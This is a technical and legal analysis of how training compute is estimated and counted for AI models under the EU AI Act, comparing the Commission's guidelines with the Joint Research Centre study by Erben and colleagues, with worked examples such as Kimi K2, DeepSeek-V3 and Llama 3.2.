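Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts architecture instead of a dense one. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

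Kimi K2 has 384 experts in such a layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one that every token passes through. It has 1.04 trillion parameters in total but only 32.6 billion active ones. The choice between the two numbers changes the estimate by a factor of 32. The same is true, though to a lesser extent, for the model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | Estimate from active | Estimate from total |
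|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32.6 billion | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| A.X K2 | 8.5 trillion | 33 billion | 688 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Both models fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when estimated with the correct parameter count, but well above it with the wrong one. For Kimi K2, the wrong estimate comes close to the American figure of 10^26. Its correct estimate of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training, but later stages would have to use more than twice as much compute as pre-training for the model to reach the EU threshold.

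The mistake is easy to make because announcements tend to lead with the total parameter count. The Commission's formula also defines P as the "total number of model parameters". That is correct for dense models, to which the formula applies, but a provider that overlooked the word "dense" and applied the formula to a sparse model would overestimate its compute many times over.

A developer can improve a model by adding inactive parameters without bringing it any closer to a compute threshold. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi K2 team added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. The models improved, although the computation per token stayed the same. To reach a given prediction error, a model with 8 times as many experts as each token used needed 1.69 times as much training compute as a model with 48 times as many.

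### Frozen parameters

Developers sometimes add new abilities to an existing model by training a small extra component while keeping the original parameters frozen. The frozen parameters are still used in the forward pass, and gradients usually have to pass back through them to reach the new component. Training skips only the calculation of how to adjust them, so each frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six.

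Meta added speech to Llama 3 in this way, with an adapter that converts speech into a form the frozen language model can process. Suppose a developer attaches an adapter with 1 billion parameters to a frozen model with 70 billion and trains it on a trillion tokens. Training takes 4 × 70 billion + 6 × 1 billion operations per token, or 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Applying the factor of six to all 71 billion parameters would overstate the total at 4.3 × 10^23. Counting only the parameters that change would give 6 × 10^21 and miss about 98% of the computation.

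Frozen parameters can also require only two operations each per token. If no trained component comes before them, gradients don't need to pass back through them, so only the forward pass is needed.

Erben and colleagues suggest a coefficient of 0.16 instead of 6 for BitNet, a design that restricts parameters to very few values and replaces most multiplications with additions. They obtained this number by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use, but energy use does not measure the number of operations. If the multiplications disappear and the additions remain, the number of operations falls by about half. Their more general advice, to calculate the operations the model actually performs, is sounder.

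### What counts as a training token

D is the number of tokens the model processes, which can be far larger than the number in the dataset because developers often make several complete passes, called epochs, through the same data. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens. It processed about 10 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the criterion for a general-purpose model. Counting each token only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

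A developer can avoid this mistake by multiplying the number of tokens per batch by the number of training steps behind the final model. Unlike a calculation from chip hours, this automatically excludes any repetition of steps after a failure.

Some developers have a language model rewrite the data instead of repeating it. The Kimi K2 team tested this on an early version of the model. After ten passes over the original text, it answered 23.8% of the questions in a factual test correctly, compared with 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. Training takes about the same compute in both cases if the rewritten versions are as long as the original. But producing the rewritten text takes extra forward passes, which D does not include.

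An outsider who knows only the amount of text must also estimate how many tokens it contains. On a sample of English, Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2 averages 3.17, so using Llama 2's average for Llama 3 would overstate D by about 24%. Rounding has a smaller effect. Meta describes its dataset as both "about 15T" tokens and 15.6 trillion, a difference of 4%.

Images and audio can be harder to count than text. If the model converts an image into tokens and processes them like text, those tokens add to D. But many image models apply the same small set of parameters repeatedly across the image, so the computation depends on the image's size as well as the number of parameters. Doubling an image's height and width roughly quadruples the computation without adding parameters. For these models, it is better to count the operations for an image of average size or to use chip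 hours. The Commission uses chip hours for its only image example, a model with one billion parameters that trained for 200,000 chip hours.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating one token of an answer takes one forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes the usual six. The total is therefore:

C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

G is the number of tokens the model processes while generating answers, including the questions, and T is the number it trains on. If it trains on everything it generates, the total is about eight operations per parameter per token. Generation accounts for a quarter of those operations but a much larger share of the time.

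Generation accounts for a larger share of the compute if the developer discards many answers. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on the best 2 trillion. Generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training uses 1.2 × 10^24. If the developer used only 6 × N × D and counted only the training tokens in D, it would miss more than 60% of the total. Whether all the generated text counts legally is a separate question.

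Other models may also have to process the answers. In direct preference optimisation, a related method, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and a frozen copy of it processes the same text for comparison. The copy needs only a forward pass, so Erben and colleagues calculate the compute as 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D. For Tülu 405B, a model by the research institute AllenAI, this came to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 150 million tokens, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. Their calculation excludes the compute used to generate the answers.

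The formula also assumes that the model produces each token in a single forward pass. If the model searches through many possible continuations first, generation can take far more compute. Erben and colleagues describe an extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Exploring many future positions before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move took 10^11 FLOP, or about 0.2% of the total.

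### What a developer knows in advance

Once a developer has settled on a design, it knows the exact number of active parameters, and changing that number usually means restarting training. The number of training tokens is easier to change. The developer may stop early if the model is no longer improving, or add data if it is still improving.

Meta's plans for Llama 3.1 405B show how small this drift can be. Before training, an extrapolation from smaller models suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula. The model Meta trained was slightly larger but used less data, and its total was 5% lower.

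Compute used after pre-training is harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, the developer does not know beforehand how long the model's answers will be or how many it will discard, and it may decide on additional long-context training only after seeing the results of pre-training. A forecast for pre-training alone can therefore be accurate to a few per cent while the forecast for the whole model is much less certain.

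Near a threshold, a small change in the number of training tokens can push the estimate over it. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a planned 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula. If the developer extends the run by 5%, the estimate passes 10^25.

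## How far the two methods agree

A developer that has both its chip records and its token count can estimate training compute in two ways. If the two results are far apart, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers have measured the gap for models whose developers published enough information for both calculations. The gap is usually small, but the comparisons cover few models, and some of the gaps are larger than the researchers suggest.

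### The published comparisons

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, made an early comparison of the two methods in its 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For "a few models", the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. According to a looser statement in a footnote, the methods tend to agree to within a factor of two.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one set on the other had an R² of 0.897. At that average gap, a provider whose first estimate is between about 7.1 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could cross the EU threshold by switching methods.

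Erben and colleagues also cite the 2022 guide as showing that the methods differ by a factor of two at most. That is stronger than the guide's wording, and their own sample seems to contradict it. In their worked example, 1.4 is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, so no ratio can be below 1. If all 23 ratios were between 1 and 2 and averaged 1.4, their standard deviation could be at most about 0.5, which would occur if 40% of them were exactly 2 and the rest exactly 1. The standard deviation is 0.68, so at least one ratio must be above 2. By similar reasoning, the largest must be between about 2.5 and 4.5. Most of the 23 models probably have a gap below 1.4, and a few have a much larger one.

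The R² of 0.897 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. R² measures how much of the variation in one set of estimates is explained by a line fitted to the other, so a constant error does not lower it. If every hardware-based estimate were exactly double the architecture-based one, R² would still be 1. R² also rises when the models in the sample span a wider range of training compute. Because that range covers many orders of magnitude, researchers usually run such regressions on logarithms. If the models typically lie a factor of ten from the average, an R² of 0.897 still leaves a typical error of about a factor of two.

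### What the samples can show

Both samples contain only models whose developers disclosed the chips, training time, parameters and data. Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report training compute. They found that, among companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The samples therefore provide little evidence about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, for which utilisation is hardest to measure.

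Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because a hardware-based estimate that uses a developer's reported MFU is not independent of the architecture-based one.

If a developer does not report utilisation, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of the same period, and considers 30–50% typical for large training runs. Guessing 30% for a run that actually reached 42% would alone produce a gap of a factor of 1.4. A developer that measures its own utilisation might therefore see a smaller gap than the study did.

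Outsiders sometimes have to guess the number format as well. For Image GPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. In Epoch's figures for 2018 to 2020, the chips researchers used had an average 16-bit peak speed six to twelve times their average 32-bit peak. A wrong guess about the format could therefore change the estimate far more than one about utilisation.

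Epoch AI recommends counting operations where possible and using chip time as a check, while Erben and colleagues want regulators to rely mainly on chip time. The recommendations differ because Epoch AI was advising people who work from published papers and have to guess utilisation, whereas a regulator can ask the developer for its logs.

Neither comparison can show how accurate the estimates are, because nobody knows the true totals for these models, and two estimates that are both 30% too low would still agree.

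### Llama 3.1 405B

For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s, which have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 38–43% utilisation that Meta reported, these chips would need 63 to 71 days of continuous training to reach that total, or 67 to 76 days to reach the more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes attention.

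Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so both results are plausible. But that range is a weak test, because architecture-based estimates that differ by a factor of two would both pass. At the same utilisation, the cluster would perform 3.2–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days and 6.4–7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 120 days.

Even with exact chip hours, the test would not be independent, because it would still use Meta's own utilisation figure. It could mainly reveal idle time counted in the hours but not in the utilisation figure.

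### DeepSeek-V3

Hardware-based estimates are much less certain when only the size of the cluster is known. Erben and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's at 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. They also cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that 8-bit training is promising, so an outsider would have to consider both the 16-bit and the 8-bit peak. With a duration of two to four months and Epoch AI's range for utilisation, the possible totals are:

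| Duration | Peak speed | Total at 30% utilisation | Total at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 16-bit | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 60 days | 8-bit | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 16-bit | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 8-bit | 1.26 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The highest total is more than six times the lowest, and half of the totals are above the EU threshold. The 8-bit totals are probably too high, because few runs use 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

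The architecture-based method gave 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training Kimi K2 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for A.X K2, both large mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 is similar, totals near the bottom of the range of 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP are the most plausible. But any architecture-based estimate within that range would match some combination of these assumptions, so agreement would mean very little without the actual chip hours and utilisation.

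### A tenfold gap in the Commission's example

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines contains training-compute estimates for eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters. The Commission uses these estimates to justify 10^23 FLOP as its criterion for a general-purpose model. One of the eight, Model H, is a 1-billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 chip hours on 80 GB H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest of the eight.

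Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's small language model. Its model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip. It also gives the exact parameter count, 1.23 billion, and up to 9 trillion training tokens, so the Commission could have checked its estimate with the other method. The simple formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure and below 10^23. With this estimate, Model H would have the lowest total of the eight.

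The card also covers a sister model with 3.21 billion parameters, for which the gap is smaller but still far outside the usual range:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours (H100) | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| Estimate from chip hours at 50% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Estimate from parameters and tokens | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Ratio | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Utilisation at which the estimates agree | 5% | 11% |

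The assumed 50% utilization is the most obvious possible cause of the disagreement, but even at 30% the hardware-based estimate for the smaller model would be six times the estimate from the other method.

Attention could explain part of the gap, since the simple formula leaves it out and the model can handle 128,000 tokens of context. Assuming a width of 2,048, half that of Llama 3 8B, attention would add about a third of the simple estimate when training on passages of 8,192 tokens, and a little over five times the estimate at 131,072. Even if Meta had trained the model only on the longest passages, the total would be about six times the simple estimate, and developers normally use such passages for a small part of training.

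Another candidate is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that larger models, here Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, give to each possible next token. The 370,000 chip hours don't include the time spent producing these probabilities. Meta lists that time separately as 86,000 hours, and its total of 916,000 hours is the sum of those 86,000 and the training hours of the two distilled models. One forward pass through the 70B model takes about 140 billion operations per token, while training the small model takes about 7.4 billion.

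The sister model, which has 2.6 times as many parameters but took only 24% more chip hours, offers a better clue. If the hours consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of parameters, the fixed part is about 314,000 hours for each model, or 85% of the smaller model's total. The proportional part then implies a utilisation of about 33%, which is normal. Two models are too few to establish this pattern, and Meta may have trained them on different amounts of data. But the comparison suggests that most of the chip hours went to something that hardly depended on the size of the finished model.

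The chips may have been idle while waiting for data. For each token, distillation has to handle a probability for every vocabulary entry, or at least for the most likely ones, and moving that much data can slow training. If the chips were idle for this reason, the lower estimate is about right and the Commission's is far too high.

Alternatively, the chips may have been training a larger model. Meta pruned the model from a larger one by removing parameters, then used distillation to recover its performance. If the 370,000 hours include training before the pruning, multiplying the tokens by the final 1.23 billion parameters undercounts the operations. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens would take 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would make the Commission's figure roughly right. The hours may also include fine-tuning, which the 9 trillion tokens don't cover.

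Meta does not break down the hours, so the comparison does not show which estimate is closer. Neither estimate includes the compute used to produce the original, unpruned model, which may also count toward a legal threshold.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator should treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two methods' estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The gap for Llama 3.2 1B is within 1% of that limit, although there is no sign that Meta misreported anything.

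### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This mean differs from each estimate by the same factor. If a developer gets 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.19 × 10^25 from the other, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

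The annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is two divided by the sum of the estimates' reciprocals. For the same two estimates, it is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The discrepancy is probably an oversight, but a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose one of the means. Erben and colleagues describe the geometric mean as the more conservative measurement, although a regulator worried about missing models would be safer using the higher estimate.

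They also say that taking the geometric mean reduces the average difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. This is true by definition, since the geometric mean of two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 differs from each by the square root of 1.4, or about 1.18. It doesn't mean that the result is within 18% of the true total, which may be at one end of the range or outside it.

Averaging the two estimates reduces the error if their errors are independent. If each estimate has a typical error of 20%, their mean has a typical error of about 14%.

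Averaging the two estimates does not cancel out errors they share. For the hypothetical long-context model with the shape of Llama 3 70B, leaving out attention lowers the estimate from just over 10^25 FLOP to 6.3 × 10^24. If the developer also leaves attention out when it calculates utilisation, its hardware-based estimate will be 6.3 × 10^24 too. The two estimates then agree, but their mean is still about 40% too low.

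Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. For Model H, the geometric mean of the two estimates is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's criterion but three times too high if the architecture-based estimate is correct. A developer that used all of Kimi K2's parameters instead of only the active ones would get 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^24. If its hardware-based estimate gave the correct figure, the mean would be 1.7 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model over the EU threshold.

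A developer that finds a 32-fold gap between the two estimates should look for the mistake before averaging them. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. If the correct hardware-based estimate is 70% of the architecture-based one, using the sparse peak speed by mistake doubles it to 140%. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 with or without the mistake, which is also the average gap in the 23-model sample.

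Erben and colleagues also treat the 18% as measurement noise, round it up to 20% and propose that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. But noise can raise or lower an estimate, whereas leaving operations out always lowers it. If developers could also omit these operations from the total, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as 8.9 × 10^24.

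The Commission considered input from the Joint Research Centre's experts when it wrote the guidelines, but it did not adopt the averaging rule or require two estimates. Providers can choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%. The Commission used only one method for each of its eight examples, calculating six from parameters and tokens and two from chip hours.

The developer with estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore not have to average them. If the true total is close to 10^25, both estimates are accurate to within 30%, and the choice of method determines whether the reported figure is above or below the threshold.

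## Which computation counts toward the total

Even a provider with perfect logs has to decide which operations to count. Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used to train a model. Recital 111 adds that this includes activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

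The words "prior to deployment" exclude the computation a model uses to answer its users, however much it improves the answers. They leave open whether much other computation counts. For example, developers run many small experiments before a large training run, and these are also meant to improve the final model. The European Commission therefore sets a general rule in Annex A.1 of its guidelines that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It then lists what to include and exclude.

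The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. In late August 2026, its website still offered the July 2025 text, unrevised.

### Two definitions of training compute

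For a model without systemic risk, the Commission defines "training compute" as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, the term means the cumulative amount of compute used for training.

A provider may therefore need a different total for each threshold. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small language model and another 4 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data for it. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The narrow total is only 8 × 10^22, because generating data doesn't update the new model's parameters, and this is below the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model.

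The narrow definition is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Generating an answer changes no parameters, but the developer then uses the answer to update them. If "directly" covers only the passes that calculate the updates, the count excludes a quarter of the operations when the model trains on everything it generates, and it can exclude more than half when the developer discards most of the answers. The Commission doesn't say whether it intends this reading. The question matters only near 10^23 FLOP, because the cumulative definition includes the computation spent generating answers either way.

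### What providers have to count

Any computation that updates the model's parameters counts toward the total, whether it happens in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commission presents this as the clearest case of its general rule.

If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The forward passes for all 100 count because the provider needed all of the samples to find those 10.

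Counting discarded synthetic text can multiply the compute attributed to a dataset. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 6 trillion tokens. If the provider keeps one token in ten, counting only the kept text would give 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission mentions only forward passes for synthetic data, so the earlier training of the model that generated the data presumably does not count.

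Reused parameters bring their history with them. If a provider merges several models, averages their parameters or starts training from an existing model, the compute that produced those parameters counts too. The Commission gives no separate reason, but the rule follows from the general one, since the new model benefits from the earlier training. For example, training a speech adapter for a frozen model with 70 billion parameters took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in an earlier calculation. If the frozen model itself took 6.3 × 10^24, the total for the combined model is about 6.6 × 10^24. (Separate rules apply if another firm makes the modification.)

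### What providers can leave out

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers need not count. It explains only half of them, and most have a borderline case that it does not address.

| Excluded compute | The Commission's reason | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data | Data that the provider generated and published itself |
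| Evaluations and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) | They do not enhance capabilities | Test transcripts that later become training data |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | They help only through lessons that humans learn | Experiments whose results a program uses automatically |
| Training parent models for distillation | None given | The parent's forward passes during distillation |
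| Training reward models and value functions | None given | Running these models to grade answers |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | None given | Training steps repeated after a crash |

The reason for excluding public synthetic data makes sense for text collected from the web, where a provider often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A provider knows where the data it generated itself came from, so the reason doesn't apply to that data, but the wording still covers it once it is publicly accessible. A provider slightly above the threshold could therefore publish a dataset and deduct the compute used to generate it. The Commission does not say whether the data must already be public when training starts, or whether publishing it just before the model's release is enough.

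The exclusion for research depends on whether humans draw the lessons. If an engineer compares twenty small runs and chooses the best settings for the large one, the small runs clearly don't count. But the reference to humans no longer fits when a program makes the choice or an AI system designs the next experiment. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, avoided this problem in the draft in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which simply excluded research, smaller test runs and the search for good settings before the large pre-training run.

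The exclusion for auxiliary models can cover a lot of computation. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the answers, and some methods also use a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. A model that trains on everything it generates uses about eight operations per parameter per token. Training a value function of the same size on the same tokens takes about six more, which the provider can leave out of the total.

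For reward models, the Commission exempts only training and doesn't mention the forward passes in which they grade answers. If the reward model is as large as the model being trained, grading adds two operations per parameter per token, which would increase the reinforcement-learning total by a quarter. Grading probably counts under the general rule, since the grades determine what the model being trained learns.

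The Commission's guidelines exempt the training of parent and auxiliary models "whether or not" they coincide with the model the provider is assessing. This phrase probably means that a provider doesn't have to count the same training twice. Read literally, it would let a provider use a model as its own teacher and then leave its pre-training out of the total. That can hardly be the intention, because any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts.

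All these exclusions are easier to apply when the provider counts operations than when it measures chip time. A hardware-based estimate includes everything that ran on the cluster and, as Erben and colleagues note, doesn't show which technique used which operations. A provider that starts from chip hours can subtract evaluations, reward-model training and other exempt work only if it has separate records of them.

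### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a provider uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 1.6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. All three count under the guidelines, so the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the model exceeds the EU threshold.

If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, the total is 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is below the threshold. The model's legal status therefore depends only on whether the data are public, since its parameters, abilities and training are the same either way.

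The share of discarded samples could also determine whether this model exceeds the threshold. With private data, the model stays above the threshold unless the provider generates at least a quarter less text. The provider could do that and still end up with the same dataset by using a generator that produces fewer unusable samples.

### The Joint Research Centre study's rules

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a more general test. They include techniques by default, so a provider has to justify leaving something out. For an unclear case, the provider asks two questions:

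1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The second question separates computation specific to one model from computation that could serve many. For example, the positions in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself were useful because they reflected the system's current ability, and they would have been much less useful for training a different model. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search that produced them. A general synthetic dataset stays useful for any model, so they treat it like a collection of human writing and leave out the compute that generated it.

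The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, set out the industry's view in a 2024 issue brief called *Measuring Training Compute*. Erben and colleagues describe the brief as a consensus among several leading developers and build their own definition on it. They largely agree with its technical advice but not with its fixed reporting timelines, and they think it needs additions to cover "cumulative" compute as the AI Act uses the term. A provider that followed only the brief might therefore leave out compute that counts in the EU.

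The study's test is less clear than it looks. Erben and colleagues apply it to direct preference optimisation, for which the developer collects prompts, has several models answer them, has another model rate the answers, and selects pairs of better and worse ones. Erben and colleagues consider all of this reusable, so they count only the training itself and the forward passes of the frozen copy of the model used for comparison.

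But some of the answers come from the model that the developer is about to train. They depend on that model's current state, so they seem to count under the second question. The same answers would count if the model had produced them during reinforcement learning. Under the study's rules, a developer could therefore reduce its total by generating and storing a large batch of answers before training, instead of alternating between generation and training. Generating the answers in advance makes no difference under the guidelines, because both kinds of answer are private data that contributed to the model's capabilities.

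### Disagreement over synthetic data

The provider with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of private synthetic data has a total of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP under the study's rules and 1.03 × 10^25 under the guidelines. Erben and colleagues give several reasons besides reusability for leaving the data out. An auditor would struggle to identify synthetic text in a dataset or work out which model wrote it. The compute per sample also varies, since one developer might keep one answer in ten and another the best one in a hundred. And they think the rules should treat a company that generates data in-house the same as one that buys it.

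The argument about discarded answers is weak when a provider generates its own data, because the provider can check its logs for how much text the model produced and doesn't need a typical compute figure per sample. It is much stronger for bought data, where only the seller knows how much it discarded.

If a provider generates a private dataset and trains five models on it, the Commission's guidelines don't say whether each model's total should include all the compute used to generate the data or a fifth of it. Counting all of it makes more sense for the presumption of high-impact capabilities, because each model benefits from the whole dataset. But the five totals would then add up to more operations than the chips performed.

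A provider can't cite the study to justify leaving out the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it should therefore count. Their arguments are better suited to a future revision of the rules.

### Merged and reused models

The Commission requires providers to include the training behind every set of parameters they combine. Erben and colleagues distinguish between ways of combining them, and in one case they arrive at a much lower total:

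| Case | Total under the guidelines | Total under the study's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One base model (6 × 10^24 FLOP) with three specialised copies (1 × 10^24 each), averaged | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Two separately trained models (6 × 10^24 each), averaged | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Two separately trained models (6 × 10^24 each), joined as experts in a new model | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |

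Erben and colleagues explicitly count a shared base only once. The Commission doesn't discuss this, but the same reading seems right for the guidelines because the chips performed that training only once. A provider that added up the full history of all three specialised copies would mistakenly count their shared base three times and get 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

When a developer joins existing models as experts, Erben and colleagues count only the training compute of the model that used the most. They argue that the new model mainly uses abilities its components already had. For ten joined models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they recommend 10^25 FLOP as the practical total, rather than 10^26.

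This rule adds up the compute of two models when they are averaged but not when they are joined as experts. That is odd, because averaging leaves one set of parameters while joining keeps both. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide computation by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, although they saw no evidence of this. The AI Office's draft guidelines proposed counting the training of every original model and named mixture-of-experts models as an example. The final guidelines drop the example but keep that rule, which does not affect an ordinary mixture-of-experts model because the developer trains its experts together from the start.

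Erben and colleagues are right that a combined total can overstate a model's abilities. Merging gives diminishing returns, and averaging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each is unlikely to produce one as capable as a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^25. They also worry that strict counting would discourage a useful technique. A provider whose combined total crossed the threshold could contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but it would first have to report the crossing.

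### The 20% exemption

Erben and colleagues propose a 20% exemption for minor operations. A provider would certify that together these operations stay below the limit, instead of tracking them in detail.

For many techniques this is sensible. Direct preference optimisation, for example, added only about 1/80,000 to the training compute of Tülu 405B, so tracking it in detail would not change any legal result. Erben and colleagues recognise that techniques that use little compute can still improve a model (the Tülu team's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2), so the regulator could ask for details and have the provider count them.

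Erben and colleagues are less clear about whether the exempt operations count toward the total if the regulator doesn't ask for them to be counted. "Exempt from detailed tracking" could mean that the provider adds a rough estimate to the total. But they also write that techniques "should still be explicitly counted" if the regulator requests it, which suggests that otherwise the techniques would not count at all.

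Near a threshold, omitting part of the computation can determine whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a provider uses 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, of which reinforcement learning makes up 15%. If the provider can omit that share, it reports 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If it can omit up to 20% of the total, it could report a figure below the threshold for any total between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

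Erben and colleagues consider such differences acceptable because thresholds distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten. This is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but a provider's duties change at exactly 10^25 FLOP, so omitting a fifth of the total matters for models just above it. A provider could easily avoid this problem by adding a rough estimate of minor operations to the total. It must already have a rough idea of their size to certify that they are below 20%, and it would not need to track each technique in detail.

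The Commission did not adopt the exemption. It allows a margin of error in the estimate, but providers cannot use that margin to leave out operations they know about.

### Teacher outputs in distillation

The Commission exempts the training of the parent model, or teacher, in distillation. It doesn't mention the forward passes that produce the teacher's probabilities, and these can cost more than training the student model that learns from them. If the teacher processes every token the student trains on, the ratio is:

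teacher's forward passes ÷ student's training ≈ teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

In distillation, a teacher with as many active parameters as the student adds a third to the student's training compute, and a teacher with three times as many doubles it.

Suppose a provider trains a student with 60 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its teacher has 500 billion active parameters, so processing the same text takes another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The student is well below the EU threshold if the teacher's processing does not count, and at about twice the threshold if it does. Excluding that processing would make distillation more useful for avoiding the rules, because a provider could train a very large teacher, never release it, and sell only the student.

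There are good reasons to count the teacher's forward passes. They contribute to the student's capabilities, and they would clearly count as synthetic data generation if the teacher had written new private text. It would be strange to exempt them just because the teacher assigned probabilities to existing text instead. Erben and colleagues count them but not the teacher's training. However, the Commission's list includes one part of distillation and omits the other, so a provider could argue that the Commission meant to exempt the whole technique.

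Generating teacher models' probabilities can take a significant amount of compute, as it did for Meta's small Llama 3.2 models. Assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 86,000 H100 hours spent on this step come to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly twice the 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP that the simple formula gives for training the model with 1.23 billion parameters. Two models used the probabilities, so a provider in Meta's position would also have to decide whether to divide this compute between them.

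Some legal advice goes further than the guidelines. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider of a model that has been distilled, or quantised (stored with fewer bits per parameter), must also count the original model's compute. This fits the Commission's rule on reused parameters in the case of quantisation, but it appears to contradict the exemption for parent models in the case of distillation.

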